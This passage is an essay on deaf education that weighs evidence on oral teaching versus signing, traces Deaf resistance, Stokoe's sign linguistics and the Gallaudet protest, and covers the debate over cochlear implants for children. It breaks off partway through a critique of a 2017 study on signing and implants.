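In 1988 the Commission on Education of the Deaf, set up by Congress, called the state of deaf education in the United States "unsatisfactory. Unacceptably so." Its chairman complained that some deaf high-school graduates still read at or below a third-grade level, roughly that of an eight- or nine-year-old (Viadero, 1988, *Federal Panel Urges Major Overhaul In Programs for the Deaf*). Education Week (1992) reported that the average deaf graduate read at a third- or fourth-grade level, while hearing students of the same age typically read at a tenth-grade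 level.

These figures aren't further evidence against oralism, because most American schools had given it up by then. About 90% used "total communication," which combines speech with signs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Value of Teaching Deaf to Speak Still Debated*. The Commission found that deaf pupils' reading scores had risen somewhat over the previous decade, particularly among younger children. But an oralist could fairly point out that most pupils still couldn't read well after schools had let signs back into the classroom.

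### Oral pupils who read well

Supporters of oral teaching also had a striking result. In 1988 Ann Geers and Jean Moog studied 100 students aged 16 and 17 who had been profoundly deaf since before they learned language and had attended only oral programs. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that their reading scores were five grades above the third-grade average for profoundly deaf Americans. Thirty read at tenth-grade level or higher, about as well as hearing students their age. Moog thought the best readers stood out mainly for their command of English vocabulary and grammar.

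The teenagers Geers and Moog tested were not typical of deaf teenagers. They had to have a normal IQ and no other significant educational handicap, and only about 10% of profoundly deaf young Americans were in oral programs. The pupils who stay in such programs until 16 are also likely to be those who do well in them. If 100 deaf children start in oral classes, and the half who have learned the least speech move to a signing school by age 12, a researcher who tests everyone at 16 will find better readers at the oral school even if both schools taught equally well. Helen Bayer, who ran deaf education for a school district near St. Louis, had great success teaching some profoundly deaf pupils to talk, but she said that for others it was a painful experience that destroyed their self-confidence. Few of those others would still have been in oral programs when Geers and Moog did their testing.

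Even allowing for selection, the thirty good readers show that some profoundly deaf children could learn to read as well as hearing children without any signing at school.

A newer British study also seems at first to favor the oral side. Herman, Roy and Kyle (2017), in *Reading and Dyslexia in Deaf Children*, tested 129 children aged 10 and 11 who had been severely or profoundly deaf from around birth. Seventy-nine used spoken English and 50 signed.

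| | Oral children | Signing children |
|---|---|---|
| Reading single words below the level for their age | 48% | 82% |
| Extremely poor at reading single words | 6% | 24% |
| Below average in understanding what they read | 60% | 84% |
| Below average in English vocabulary | 70% | 88% |
| Average delay in reading single words | 2 years | 3 years |

The two groups differed in much more than how they communicated. Nearly three-quarters of the signing children had speech that was hard to understand, while almost all the oral children had at least average speech, partly because Herman and her colleagues had dropped two children from the oral group whose speech was too unclear. About 22% of the signers had additional health difficulties, compared with about 10% of the oral children. In *Predictors of reading development in deaf children* (2010), an earlier study that followed deaf children for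 three years, the best readers tended to have milder hearing losses and earlier diagnoses, and to prefer speech. A child who hears a little more will find both talking and reading easier, so good speech and good reading can occur together even if speech lessons didn't cause the good reading.

Most of the signing children hadn't grown up with fluent signing either. Thirty-six of the 50 had hearing parents, and their schools used anything from British Sign Language to English with a few signs added. The nine who had two deaf parents read about as well as the oral group. Herman and colleagues suggest that early, good-quality signing supports reading and that late or patchy signing doesn't. But nine children is a very small sample, and another result complicates the explanation. The signing group as a whole understood British Sign Language about as well as expected for their age, yet most of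 them read badly. Their English vocabulary predicted their reading better than their sign vocabulary did, so a deaf child who signs well evidently still needs to be taught English.

The oral children in this study also had technology that did not exist in 1880. Sixty-one percent used cochlear implants and the others had digital hearing aids, so their results provide little evidence of what speech and lip-reading could do for a child who heard almost nothing.

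### How a child can miss a first language

A hearing baby hears people talking from birth and picks up their language without lessons. Children seem to learn language best in their first few years, which researchers call the critical period for it. Someone who gets little language in those years can learn a good deal later, but usually doesn't catch up completely.

A deaf child of hearing parents could go years without learning a language. The Commission on Education of the Deaf found that Americans often failed to identify deafness until a child was between three and six. The family then enrolled the child in an oral program, where some young deaf children understood as little as 5% of what people said to them. Critics of oral preschools told the *Los Angeles Times* that many pupils spent a few years there unable to communicate in any form. If the child still didn't learn to speak, they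 might move to a school that used sign language and begin a first language at nine or twelve.

Reading couldn't make up for the language deaf children missed in speech, because children don't seem able to learn a first language from print. Goldin-Meadow and Mayberry point out in *How Do Profoundly Deaf Children Learn to Read?* (2001) that a reader has to know a language and also work out how the printed words represent it. Sounding out a word helps a hearing child who already knows it by ear, but not a child who has never met the word in any form.

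Research on adults shows that the effects last for decades. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* describes a study of 30 deaf adults who had used American Sign Language (ASL) every day for at least thirty years. Some had signed from birth with deaf parents, some had started at a school for the deaf between four and six, and some had started after twelve. All three groups understood basic word order almost perfectly. But those who started after twelve had trouble with the changes in a sign's form that carry grammatical information. They left out required parts and used fixed signs where altered ones were needed. Even those who started between four and six did worse than those who had signed from birth.

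Age may not fully explain the disadvantage of starting to sign at school. *On the Reliability of the Notion of Native Signer and Its Risks* acknowledges that deaf parents probably sign more, and more fluently, than the people a child meets in a classroom. But many deaf parents learned to sign late themselves, so better signing at home is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

*Argument ordering in simple sentences* describes the most severe cases, eleven deaf people who had little contact with any language until they were between 9 and 21. They had since used ASL for about twenty years on average, but their late start still affected how they handled sign order in simple sentences. Nine had grown up outside the United States with little or no special schooling. Their histories show the effects of lacking language, but an oral school with daily English lessons would usually have given a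 child more language than they had.

Learning to sign late does much less harm, if any, to someone who already has a language. Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012), in *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, asked deaf users of British Sign Language to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Among people who had started to sign by about the age of eight, those who started later did worse, but after eight the exact starting age made no difference. Those who started after eight seem to have learned English first and then used it to learn signing as a second language. Oral teaching had apparently given them what a child most needs from it, a first language.

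### Deaf children of deaf parents

If signing damages a child's grasp of English, as the Milan delegates believed, deaf children who sign from birth should be the worst readers. Mayberry tested this in a study that she and Goldin-Meadow describe, comparing deaf children aged 7 to 15 who had deaf parents with those who had hearing parents. The two groups had the same degree of hearing loss and did not differ in nonverbal intelligence or how well they spoke. Most attended day schools where teachers spoke English while signing in English word order.

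Mayberry gave the children simple stories in ASL, signed English and print, and asked questions about each. At ages seven to nine, the children of deaf parents and those of hearing parents both answered fewer than half the questions about the printed stories correctly. By 13 to 15, the children of deaf parents got nearly all of them right, while those of hearing parents got only half. The children who had signed most became the better readers, and signing at home had not made their speech worse.

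In a 1983 experiment, Treiman and Hirsh-Pasek asked deaf and hearing people to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The deaf participants were good readers, at a seventh- or eighth-grade level. Hearing readers made more mistakes when the words sounded alike, as in "she chose three shows to see at the theater," but deaf readers didn't. Deaf readers had trouble with "I ate the apples at home yesterday," in which four words have similar signs in ASL. They were apparently translating the English into signs as they read.

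Deaf parents differ from hearing parents in other ways that could help with reading. They tend to notice a child's deafness sooner and be less upset by it, so the child may start suitable schooling earlier and get more support at home. Goldin-Meadow and Mayberry doubt that this explains everything, because some children of hearing parents in Mayberry's study read as well as children of deaf parents. Those hearing parents had consistently signed English with their children, and the children had become fluent. Hearing parents who manage that are probably unusually devoted, which may help a child's reading in other ways. Researchers can't randomly assign deaf babies to signing and speaking families to settle the point.

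Another study comes closer to isolating the effect of learning a first language early. *The influence of language deprivation in early childhood on L2 processing* reports that Mayberry and Lock tested the English of three groups. Deaf people who had signed from birth did about as well as hearing people who had grown up speaking another language. Deaf people who had learned their first language late did significantly worse than both. An early first language, whether spoken or signed, therefore seems to make English easier to learn later.

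Some educators accept this and still doubt that signing can help children much with advanced reading. Gregory and Watson cite an argument by Mayer and Wells (1996) that written words and signs are too different to support each other in advanced schoolwork. Others reply that reading also depends on ideas and shared experience, which a child can acquire in any language. Herman and her colleagues' results suggest that Mayer and Wells were right to worry about English itself, but their argument gives no reason to withhold signing from a child who has no other language.

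### What happens to the adults

Recent studies of deaf adults find that many of these difficulties continue. *Predictors of health literacy among Deaf American Sign Language users* compared Deaf and hearing patients with almost identical general cognitive ability scores. The Deaf patients read English at about a grade 7.7 level, compared with 9.4 for the hearing patients, and their odds of having inadequate health literacy were 3.7 times as high. Among the Deaf patients, health literacy tended to be higher in those who signed more fluently and in those who read English better. An oralist who thinks signing competes with learning would have expected the fluent signers to do worse.

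Few of these studies can show how much of the problem began in early childhood. *An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents*, a review that argues for giving every deaf baby a sign language, links a lack of early signing to weaker working memory, planning, number skills, reading and writing. Most of the links are correlations, and the review acknowledges that the research on children with hearing aids or implants is too varied to compare properly. *Health literacy of the Deaf community*, a review of research on deaf adults, attributes their lower literacy and incomes to early language deprivation, but also to inaccessible information, discrimination and limited access to jobs.

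Those later barriers matter for judging the promise to restore deaf people to society. According to *When Education Pays Less*, deaf adults with more education are more likely to have jobs and earn higher wages, but they seem to gain less from education than hearing people do. The likely reasons include trouble communicating at work and fewer promotions. If a deaf accountant's colleagues won't write things down for her, her primary school is probably not to blame.

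### How much is speech worth?

On the evidence since 1979, the delegates were wrong to expect deaf children in general to learn to speak clearly and lip-read easily. They were also wrong that signing weakens a child's command of language, and for many children the lack of signing did more damage. A milder version of their claim that signing harms speech still holds. Mayberry's results suggest that signing at home needn't harm speech, but learning to speak without hearing takes a great deal of practice, and signing at school can leave less time for it. Moog said that pupils in total communication programs got only two or three half-hour speech lessons a week and ended up mostly signing.

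Research alone can't settle how many of those hours should go to speech. Suppose a deaf girl could spend thousands of hours in lessons and learn to talk to strangers and follow most of what her grandmother says. She could instead spend those hours on history and chess club, in a language she understands without effort, and write notes to her grandmother. Researchers might be able to tell her parents how well she would speak and read in either case, but not which childhood would be better, because that depends on how much it matters to her to talk with hearing people and how much she minds the strain. Moog predicted that a whole generation of deaf children would be angry that nobody had taught them to talk. If they were, their anger would be evidence about what they valued, though the next generation might feel differently. That evidence would also bear only on the choice between speech and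 signing, since a person can wish for better speech without wishing to hear.

An education in speech left 70% of the pupils Conrad tested with speech that was too hard to understand, so even someone who valued speech above everything else had little reason to defend what their schools had done. Teaching by speech alone was a real choice for children like the thirty good readers in St. Louis, but nobody could be sure in advance which children those would be.

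## How did Deaf people resist, and what changed educators' minds?

Deaf Americans began to organize nationally just before the delegates voted at Milan. Their first national convention opened in Cincinnati on 25 August 1880 and founded what became the National Association of the Deaf (NAD). Edmund Booth, who chaired it, announced that those attending had come to discuss the needs of deaf people as a class. The Milan congress sat from 6 to 11 September, according to the University of Oregon's *Deaf Resistance*, so the NAD's *Our History* has the order wrong when it presents the Milan vote as the catalyst for the association's founding.

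The new National Association of the Deaf opposed oralism, and its *NAD History* records an 1893 resolution against pure oralism as a universal method. In Britain, a royal commission recommended in 1889 that every deaf child should have the chance to learn by the pure oral system. The next year, deaf people and their supporters founded the British Deaf and Dumb Association, now the British Deaf Association. Francis Maginn, the deaf missioner who did most to start it, had studied at Gallaudet's college in Washington and wanted British schools to adopt the combined system.

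These campaigners didn't reject speech. Thomas Fox, who became the NAD's president in 1893, had lost his hearing at ten and still spoke clearly. He taught at a New York school for the deaf for about fifty years and wanted pupils to have lessons in speech and lip-reading as well as classes in sign. But he called it "a measure of cruelty" to stop deaf children signing in the playground.

### Where signing survived

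Burch argues that oralism never took over American schools as completely as its supporters hoped. Even at its height, she writes, the vast majority of schools used some form of the combined method. This seems to conflict with Edwards's figure that over 80% of pupils were taught without signs by the First World War. Both could be right, because a school could teach most of its pupils orally and keep a signing department for those it had given up on. In that case, a count of schools would make signing look more common in lessons than it was.

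Pupils also saw signing outside their academic classes. Some schools moved deaf teachers into the workshops, where pupils spent much of the day, and these teachers signed. By 1940 about two in five vocational teachers at residential schools were Deaf. Deaf ministers preached in sign in school chapels, even at most oral schools.

Nebraska went furthest in trying to eliminate signing. A 1911 law required its state school to teach by speech and lip-reading and to exclude signs and finger-spelling. Staff there later conceded that the children learned signs from each other and that most joined the Deaf community after leaving school. In Georgia, a superintendent who favored oralism complained that "once a signer, the pupil is always a signer." At a New York school in the 1920s, Ernest Marshall, from the third generation of a Deaf family, helped his classmates sign more fluently.

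Deaf adults resisted through their clubs and newspapers. The Los Angeles Silent Club, founded in 1919, had more than 150 members within a year and put on skits that mocked oral teachers. In one skit, its founder wore a thick blond wig to play Alice Terry, a leading member, and attacked an "oral teacher" on stage, which delighted Terry. Graduates of oral schools often joined such clubs without knowing how to sign, and many learned there. Newspapers run by Deaf people became more important once oralist superintendents controlled what school papers printed.

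Sometimes resistance changed a school's policy. In the 1930s the Georgia Association of the Deaf campaigned against the state school's superintendent, pointing out that in more than fifteen years no pupil had done well enough to enter Gallaudet College. His successor promised to use the combined method, and by 1939 pupils were signing in class again. Burch reports similar victories in Illinois, Idaho, Louisiana and Texas, but campaigns in Nebraska, Virginia and New Jersey failed.

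### Veditz's film

George Veditz, the NAD's president from 1904 to 1910, feared that the best signers would die before a new generation could learn from them. The NAD raised $5,000 to film them, and in 1913 he recorded his own speech in ASL, about fifteen minutes long. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the film entered the National Film Registry in 2010.

In *The Preservation of the Sign Language*, Veditz (1913) defended signing partly by its results. He said deaf people in France and Germany admitted that deaf Americans were more successful and happier, and attributed this to the use of signs in American schools. He gave no figures, and deaf Americans could have been better off for other reasons. But he also called signing beautiful and asked deaf people to guard it as "the noblest gift God has given" them. Better test scores from oral schools might have answered his claim about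 results, but would have had no bearing on this second argument.

### Whom the movement left out

The NAD chose signers it considered masters, and nearly all of them were well-educated men. Its leaders could be harsh about everyone else's signing. Tom Anderson, its president in the 1940s, complained that "mongrel gibberish" was replacing the eloquent signs of his youth. Elizabeth Peet, a dean at Gallaudet College, compared the signs that children made up in oral schools to weeds. These leaders had spent years defending their language from hearing people who despised it, and they described other deaf people's signing in much the same terms those hearing people used.

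Black deaf people fared far worse. Southern states taught them in separate schools, and Louisiana had none until 1938. Pupils at Mississippi's Black school worked a farm that also supported the white school. Only six of them graduated from high school between 1873 and 1933, while the white school sent twenty pupils on to Gallaudet College. North Carolina's Black school, founded in 1868, had no graduates until after 1932. Gallaudet admitted no Black students until the 1950s. The National Association of the Deaf (NAD) gave women the vote in 1964 and admitted Black members in 1965. Burch found no evidence that Deaf organizations campaigned for Black pupils, although the NAD reports in its history that it advocated schools for them in 1904.

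Oralists mostly ignored these schools, so the pupils went on signing and developed their own variety of sign language, now known as Black ASL. But signing alone did not ensure a good education, since children who could sign all day still learned little from untrained teachers in nearly bare classrooms.

Some deaf people preferred speech. Mabel Hubbard Bell, Alexander Graham Bell's wife, lost her hearing at five, became an expert lip-reader and mostly avoided other deaf people. In 1964, deaf adults who communicated by speech formed their own section of the association her husband had founded. The National Association of the Deaf had no more right to speak for deaf people who preferred speech than hearing teachers had to speak for signers.

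### What Stokoe found

Most linguists of the 1950s would have agreed with the oralists that signing was not a real language. Leonard Bloomfield, a leading American linguist, wrote in 1933 that "gesture languages are merely developments of ordinary gesture" (quoted in *Speech Writing and Sign*).

William Stokoe, a hearing professor of English, joined Gallaudet College in 1955. After three weeks of training in sign vocabulary, he began to teach, speaking English while making some of the signs. Liddell (2003), in *Grammar, Gesture, and Meaning in American Sign Language*, recounts that Stokoe noticed the students signed quite differently among themselves. By his second year he was convinced they were using a language of their own.

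*Sign Language Structure* (Stokoe, 1960) analyzed signs into location, handshape and movement. *A History of Sign Linguistics* (Van der Hulst and Sandler, 2025) lists symbols for 12 locations, 19 handshapes and 24 movements in Stokoe's system. Signers reuse these parts to make thousands of signs, much as English speakers make all their words from about 45 sounds.

The ASL signs for "father" and "mother" differ only in where the signer places the hand. To sign FATHER, a signer opens one hand, spreads the fingers and taps the thumb against the forehead. The same handshape and movement mean MOTHER at the chin and FINE at the breastbone. At the base of the neck they mean nothing, but they could form a sign, just as "blick" could be an English word.

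Signs have fixed, contrasting parts, as words do. A signer who taps the wrong side of the forehead has still signed FATHER, but oddly, as if with an accent. The gesture becomes another sign, or no sign at all, only when the hand leaves the forehead area. In mime, small changes can alter the meaning, so someone miming a fish can show a slightly bigger one by holding their hands a little further apart. Linguists already regarded building meaningful words from meaningless pieces as a hallmark of human language, and Stokoe had found the same arrangement in signing.

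The location in this pair may carry some meaning, since ASL has several signs for male relatives at the forehead and for female relatives at the chin. *Do signers gesture?* (Emmorey, 1999) gives a clearer example in APPLE and CANDY, which differ only in handshape. The index finger is bent for APPLE and straight for CANDY, and neither shape means anything by itself. Other signs resemble what they stand for, but van der Hulst and Sandler report that hearing people in experiments by Edward Klima and Ursula Bellugi still couldn't guess their meanings.

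Pairs like these refute the claim that signs are mere gesture, but they don't show that signers can build complex sentences or discuss abstract ideas. Other researchers showed this over the next two decades by working out ASL's grammar. Klima and Bellugi also used memory experiments and "slips of the hand," the signing equivalent of slips of the tongue, to show that signers' minds use the parts Stokoe had described.

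Stokoe persuaded few people at first. According to Liddell, both Deaf and hearing students and teachers at Gallaudet thought he must be crazy. *William Stokoe and the discipline of sign language linguistics* describes his initial impact on both linguistics and education as minimal. Liddell says opinion turned sometime between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s. Van der Hulst and Sandler note that some signers still doubt that they have a real language, because hearing teachers have so often told them they don't.

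### Signs return to the classroom

American schools began allowing signs again around 1970, under an approach called total communication, but few used ASL. Most teachers spoke English and signed the main words at the same time, as Stokoe's employers had taught him to do. Liddell transcribes a video of a high-school teacher who said "If you copy words from an encyclopedia" while signing "if soap word from encyclopedia." She had confused two similar signs and left out several words that a deaf pupil would have needed. The missing grammar was the bigger problem, because the pupils would have received broken English even with the right sign.

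This weakens the oralists' argument that bringing back signs had done little for reading, because many pupils in the 1970s and 1980s saw signs all day without seeing much fluent language. Sweden went further in 1981, when its parliament recognized that deaf people needed to be bilingual. Its deaf schools began to teach in Swedish Sign Language alongside written Swedish. The NAD issued a paper on bilingual education with ASL in 1993.

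### Deaf President Now

By 1988, Gallaudet University had gone 124 years without a deaf president. The National Association of the Deaf had called for one in October 1987. On 6 March 1988, the trustees chose Elisabeth Zinser, who didn't know how to sign and was the only hearing candidate among the three finalists. Students blocked the gates and shut down the campus, with support from many staff and alumni.

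The protesters demanded that Zinser make way for a deaf president, that Jane Spilman resign as chair of the board, that deaf people hold a majority of the board's seats, and that nobody be punished for protesting. Zinser resigned on 10 March. Three days later, a week after the protest began, the trustees gave in on every point. Philip Bravin, a deaf trustee, replaced Spilman, and the board appointed I. King Jordan, a deaf dean at the university, as president.

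Jordan had lost his hearing in a motorcycle accident at 21 and spoke fluent English. The students gladly accepted him, which suggests that they cared less about a president's upbringing than about hearing people's habit of making decisions for them. Gallaudet already taught in sign, so the protest was about power rather than teaching methods.

### Sign languages in law

Finland and Uganda mentioned sign language in their constitutions in 1995. New Zealand made its sign language an official language in 2006, and South Africa did the same in 2023. Italy, where the Milan delegates had met, recognized Italian Sign Language in 2021. Japan passed a law to promote sign language in June 2025. Under the United Nations' 2006 disability convention, governments should help people learn sign language and promote the deaf community's linguistic identity. The United States has no federal law recognizing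 ASL, though many states let pupils count it as a foreign language.

These laws differ considerably in what they offer deaf people. New Zealand's gives people the right to use New Zealand Sign Language in court. Britain's 2022 act recognizes British Sign Language in England, Wales and Scotland and requires the government to report on how its departments use it, but it doesn't entitle anyone to an interpreter or deaf children to lessons in it. A family with a deaf baby may gain more from a free weekly signing class than from official status for the language.

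### What did the work?

Decades of poor results had changed few minds. In 1924 and 1925 researchers used the newly invented audiometer to test pupils at 29 schools. They found that pupils at oral day schools could hear more than pupils at residential schools that mostly used the combined method, so the oral schools' better speakers had an advantage from the start. Burch writes that the findings made no impression on the oralists. In 1937 the NAD was still complaining that day schools sent their slow pupils to residential schools and then boasted about the oral method. Conrad's bleak results for British school leavers came out in 1979, too late to explain the change in America.

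Research in the 1960s probably did more to change educators' minds. As in Mayberry's later study, deaf children who had signed from birth did better, and the results came out when Congress was already hearing that oral teaching had failed most pupils.

Linguistics can't have been the main reason American schools brought signs back, because they did so while most people still thought ASL wasn't a language, and they mixed signs with speech in a way that ignored ASL's grammar. Linguistics had more to do with the bilingual schools and official recognition of sign languages that came later, since neither was likely while people regarded signing as mime.

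The Gallaudet protest also came too late to explain the return of signs, though local campaigns like Georgia's had succeeded much earlier. By the time of the Gallaudet protest, deaf people had gained from the wider disability rights movement. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 banned discrimination against disabled people in federally funded programs, and the NAD says it led a national protest and sit-in in 1977 to make the government issue the law's regulations.

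Educators most likely changed their minds because research on deaf children gave them a reason to allow signs again, and civil rights politics made them more willing to listen to a complaint that deaf people had been making since at least 1893. The evidence for the influence of civil rights politics is mostly its timing. Linguists then changed people's idea of what good signing in a school would look like.

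### What could an observer have learned in 1900?

In 1900, anyone wondering whether deaf children should sign could have asked deaf adults, who had been through the schools. Members of the NAD, which had passed its resolution in 1893, opposed teaching by speech alone, and many wanted speech lessons as well as signs.

Deaf adults could also have told the observer what to check. Burch reports that they complained that the pupils oralists showed off in public had usually learned to talk before going deaf, or could still hear a little, and had practiced hard for the occasion. Anyone could have tested this by asking when each child lost their hearing. An observer who doubted that signs could express abstract ideas could have gone to a Deaf church and asked the congregation what the sermon was about. Some linguistic evidence was also available. Roch-Ambroise Bébian, a hearing teacher in Paris,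 had published a system for writing signs in 1825, with about 200 symbols for their parts.

But the people at an NAD convention were not a fair sample of deaf people. Those who managed well with speech had less reason to come, and Burch warns that few records survive from Deaf workers, women or Black people. A careful observer would also have looked for former pupils of oral schools. Many of them took up signing as adults, after years of lessons meant to prevent it. Their choice is better evidence than a schoolchild's habit, because they had tried living by speech and could compare it with signing. It isn't evidence about the former pupils who never went to a Deaf club.

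None of this would have shown whether deaf adults wanted to stay deaf or hoped for deaf children. Burch quotes a deaf man who wrote in 1919 that deafness was neither a crime nor a mental defect, and who called deaf people "handicapped" in the same sentence. An observer would still have had to ask him whether he would rather hear.

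## Should deaf children be given cochlear implants?

In June 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a cochlear implant for deaf children aged two and over. Hearing parents had long had to choose between speech and signing. Now they also had to decide whether a surgeon should operate on a child who was often otherwise healthy.

### How an implant works

In most children born deaf, the cochlea (the coiled organ of the inner ear) can't turn sound into nerve signals properly, but the auditory nerve beyond it still works. A hearing aid makes sounds louder, which does little good if the cochlea can't use them. A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part. The user wears a microphone and a small processor that sorts sound by pitch. A transmitter sends the result through the skin to a receiver surgically placed under the scalp, which sends pulses of current along a thin string of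 electrodes inside the cochlea. *Cochlear Implants* (2003), a report from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), explains that these pulses stimulate the surviving fibers of the auditory nerve. Electrodes near the entrance to the cochlea produce high-pitched sensations and those deeper inside produce lower ones, roughly as in a hearing ear.

The device that the FDA approved in 1990 had 22 channels, while a healthy cochlea has about 3,500 cells that pass sound to the brain. The signal is therefore coarse. Speech in a quiet room can come through well, but it is hard to make out a tune or one voice among several. A child who takes the processor off to sleep or swim is deaf again, and the operation may destroy any hearing left in that ear.

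Someone who goes deaf after learning to speak can use their memory of speech to fill gaps in what they hear through the implant, but a baby born deaf has to learn what sounds mean from the implant itself, which takes years of practice.

### Why parents can't leave it to the child

Children best learn to make sense of sound through an implant in the first years of life, while the brain is still developing the ability to process sound. *Benefits of bilateral cochlear implantation in children*, a review of research on children with one or two implants, cites a study in which those who received their first implant before 12 months had larger vocabularies and used more complex sentences than those who received it later. Parents who arrange surgery that early may also be better informed or wealthier, so age may not explain the whole difference. But researchers keep finding the same pattern, and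 US regulators have responded by lowering the minimum age for implantation. It was 12 months by 2001, and in 2020 the FDA reduced it to nine months for one manufacturer's device.

A deaf nine-month-old is too young to decide whether to have a cochlear implant. If her parents wait until she is sixteen to ask her, they will have largely made the decision for her, because an implant at that age would probably never let her follow speech easily. Implanting her as a baby isn't fully reversible either. At sixteen she could stop using the processor and learn to sign, but she couldn't recover any natural hearing that the surgery had destroyed. If nobody had signed with her when she was small, she would also have missed the chance to acquire signing as a small child does.

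### From condemnation to conditional acceptance

In February 1991 the National Association of the Deaf, deaf Americans' main organization, responded to the FDA with *Cochlear Implants in Children*, a position paper that "deplores" the approval. Harlan Lane, a hearing psychologist and historian of deaf people, chaired the task force that wrote it. The paper complained that the manufacturer had reported on only 200 children, and that nobody had shown that children deaf from an early age would learn English better with an implant than with hearing aids or with nothing. It also complained that the FDA had formally consulted surgeons, speech scientists, manufacturers and parents, but no deaf organizations. Finally, it argued that Americans shouldn't change a child biologically so that the child "will belong to the majority rather than the minority".

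The scientific complaint was reasonable at the time. CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention Ad Hoc Group* (2001), the transcript of a teleconference held by the American public health agency, includes a talk by Karen Kirk on how well implants work. She recalled that the first children to receive them were usually over five and got "really very modest" results. They could pick up the rhythm of speech and some vowels, but understood little by listening alone.

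The 1991 paper also stated that deaf adults "overwhelmingly decline" implants when they have the choice. Some of them surely preferred to remain deaf, but declining an implant shows only that they didn't think the device was worth having. Even an adult who would love to hear has good reason to refuse if he has never heard, because an implant so late in life would mostly give him sounds he couldn't interpret.

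Surgeons carried on. By late 1993 more than 1,700 children had implants, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

In 2000 Josh Aronson's documentary *Sound and Fury* showed the dispute dividing one family, the Artinians of Long Island. Chris Artinian and his wife, both hearing, chose an implant for their deaf baby, despite opposition from her deaf parents. Chris's brother Peter, Peter's wife Nita and their daughter Heather were all deaf. Heather, who was about five, had asked for an implant. Her parents looked into it, decided that she might lose her Deaf identity, and refused. A few years later they changed their minds. Heather received an implant at nine, and her mother got one too.

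In the same year as the film, the National Association of the Deaf issued a new statement, which the CDC reproduced. The association recognized parents' right to make informed choices for their children and respected their choice to use implants. It welcomed members whatever technology they used, and noted that many people with implants sign and take part in the Deaf community. But it insisted that an implant is not a cure, that parents still had a reasonable basis for declining one, and that families who choose surgery should go on signing. It also complained that doctors advise parents on matters outside medicine, saying that doctors may be experts on the inner ear but "are not experts regarding the inner lives of deaf children and adults".

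Most deaf organizations now hold a similar view. The Canadian Association of the Deaf does not object to adults choosing implants but questions surgery on young children. In Britain, the National Deaf Children's Society's *Implantable hearing devices position statement* (2016) supports parents who decline implants, as long as they don't neglect the child's need for language. The National Association of the Deaf's *Implications of Language Deprivation* cites an estimate that perhaps 70% of deaf children lack full access to language, and calls this an urgent health crisis. DeLuzio (2026), in *Spoken language vs Sign Language*, a review for Canadian audiologists, agrees with Gallaudet University that the emphasis has moved from fighting implants to encouraging visual language for children who have them. Some opposition remains, and *Regulatory agencies and cochlear implants* (2021) calls on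 the FDA to review its approval of implants for children still at the age for learning a first language.

Cochlear implants have become common. The NIDCD estimated that about 65,000 American children had received them by the end of 2019. Samuels (2017) reports in *Fierce Debate Over Sign-Language Use by Some Deaf Students* that most hearing parents of severely or profoundly deaf children in the United States choose implants.

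### How well do implanted children learn to speak?

In the best-known early study, published in 2010, the ear surgeon John Niparko and his colleagues followed 188 children who had received implants before the age of five at six American centers, along with 97 hearing children. Over three years, the deaf children's scores for understanding speech rose by about 10 points a year, roughly twice what their progress before surgery would have predicted. Their own speech also improved faster than predicted, and those who had surgery youngest improved fastest. On average, though, the deaf children were still behind the hearing children at the end of the study.

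The delay extended beyond speech. *Symbolic Play and Novel Noun Learning in Deaf and Hearing Children*, from the same project, tested whether children could attach a new word to an unfamiliar object. The 180 deaf children typically learned to do this about a year and a half late, and hardly caught up. They were also late to start pretending that one thing was another, such as that a wooden block was a bed.

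Children now receive implants earlier, often in both ears. Across the four studies combined in the review of bilateral implants, children with two implants understood more spoken words than children with one. The difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, enough to move an average child with one implant to about the 74th percentile of that group.

Results still vary widely. *Forecasting Spoken Language Development in Children With Cochlear Implants*, published in December 2025, covers 278 children in Chicago, Hong Kong and Melbourne. In Chicago, the average score of children learning English rose from 75 before surgery to 292 three years later, but the standard deviation by then was 129. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a sixth of the children scored below 163 and another sixth above 421.

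The Melbourne researchers used tests that compare each child with hearing children of the same age, whose average score is 100. Their group started at 74, reached 85 within two years and fell to 70 in the third. A child can learn many new words in a year and still score lower, because hearing children are learning words too.

Few studies follow children into adulthood. *Teenagers and Young Adults with Cochlear Implants* describes 50 people aged 12 to 22 who received their first implant at about 16 months on average. All but one used spoken language, whereas most of the deaf school leavers Conrad studied in the 1970s had speech that people could hardly understand. But the implant researchers invited only people who followed the standard school curriculum, fewer than half of the 109 they invited took part, and those who did had highly educated parents. The results show how well children can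 do after early surgery, but parents can't take them as the odds for their own child.

### Does signing get in the way?

Many clinicians have advised parents to stop signing once a child has an implant, or never to start. One reason is a theory called visual takeover. In deaf people, areas of the brain that usually process sound can start responding to sight instead, and people in whom this has happened tend to do worse with implants. Giraud and Lee concluded in 2007 that signing in the first three years "locks the language system into a vision-only configuration". The other reason is an older worry that signing takes up waking hours a child needs for speech.

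A long period without any language, rather than signing, might explain both the change in the brain and the poor speech that the takeover theory attributes to signing. *How does visual language affect crossmodal plasticity and cochlear implant success?*, a 2013 review, found no persuasive grounds for blaming signing. *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination*, a 2024 brain-imaging study of adults, found that among those who had received implants early, the age at which they were first exposed to ASL made no difference to brain activity while they distinguished speech sounds.

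The argument about waking hours has better support. *Early sign language exposure and cochlear implantation benefits* (Geers, Mitchell and colleagues, 2017), the study that oralists now cite most, compared 97 implanted children. It was led by Ann Geers, whose work on oral teenagers in the 1980s had favored teaching by speech. The parents of 35 children had not signed with them in the three years after surgery, 26 children had seen signs for up to about a year, and the rest had seen signs throughout. Over 70% of the children whose parents had not signed reached age-appropriate spoken language, compared with 39% of those who saw signs for three years or more. Listeners understood an average of 70% of the first group's speech and 51% of the second's. The first group also read better by the end of elementary school.

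About 25 deaf and hearing scientists soon replied to the study. *Deaf children need language, not (just) speech* (Hall, Hall and Caselli, 2019) sets out the main objections. One is that the study didn't measure exposure to a sign language. A child counted as signing if at least a tenth of the language she received was in any manual system, including baby signs and English with a few signs added, and nobody tested how well the parents or children signed.

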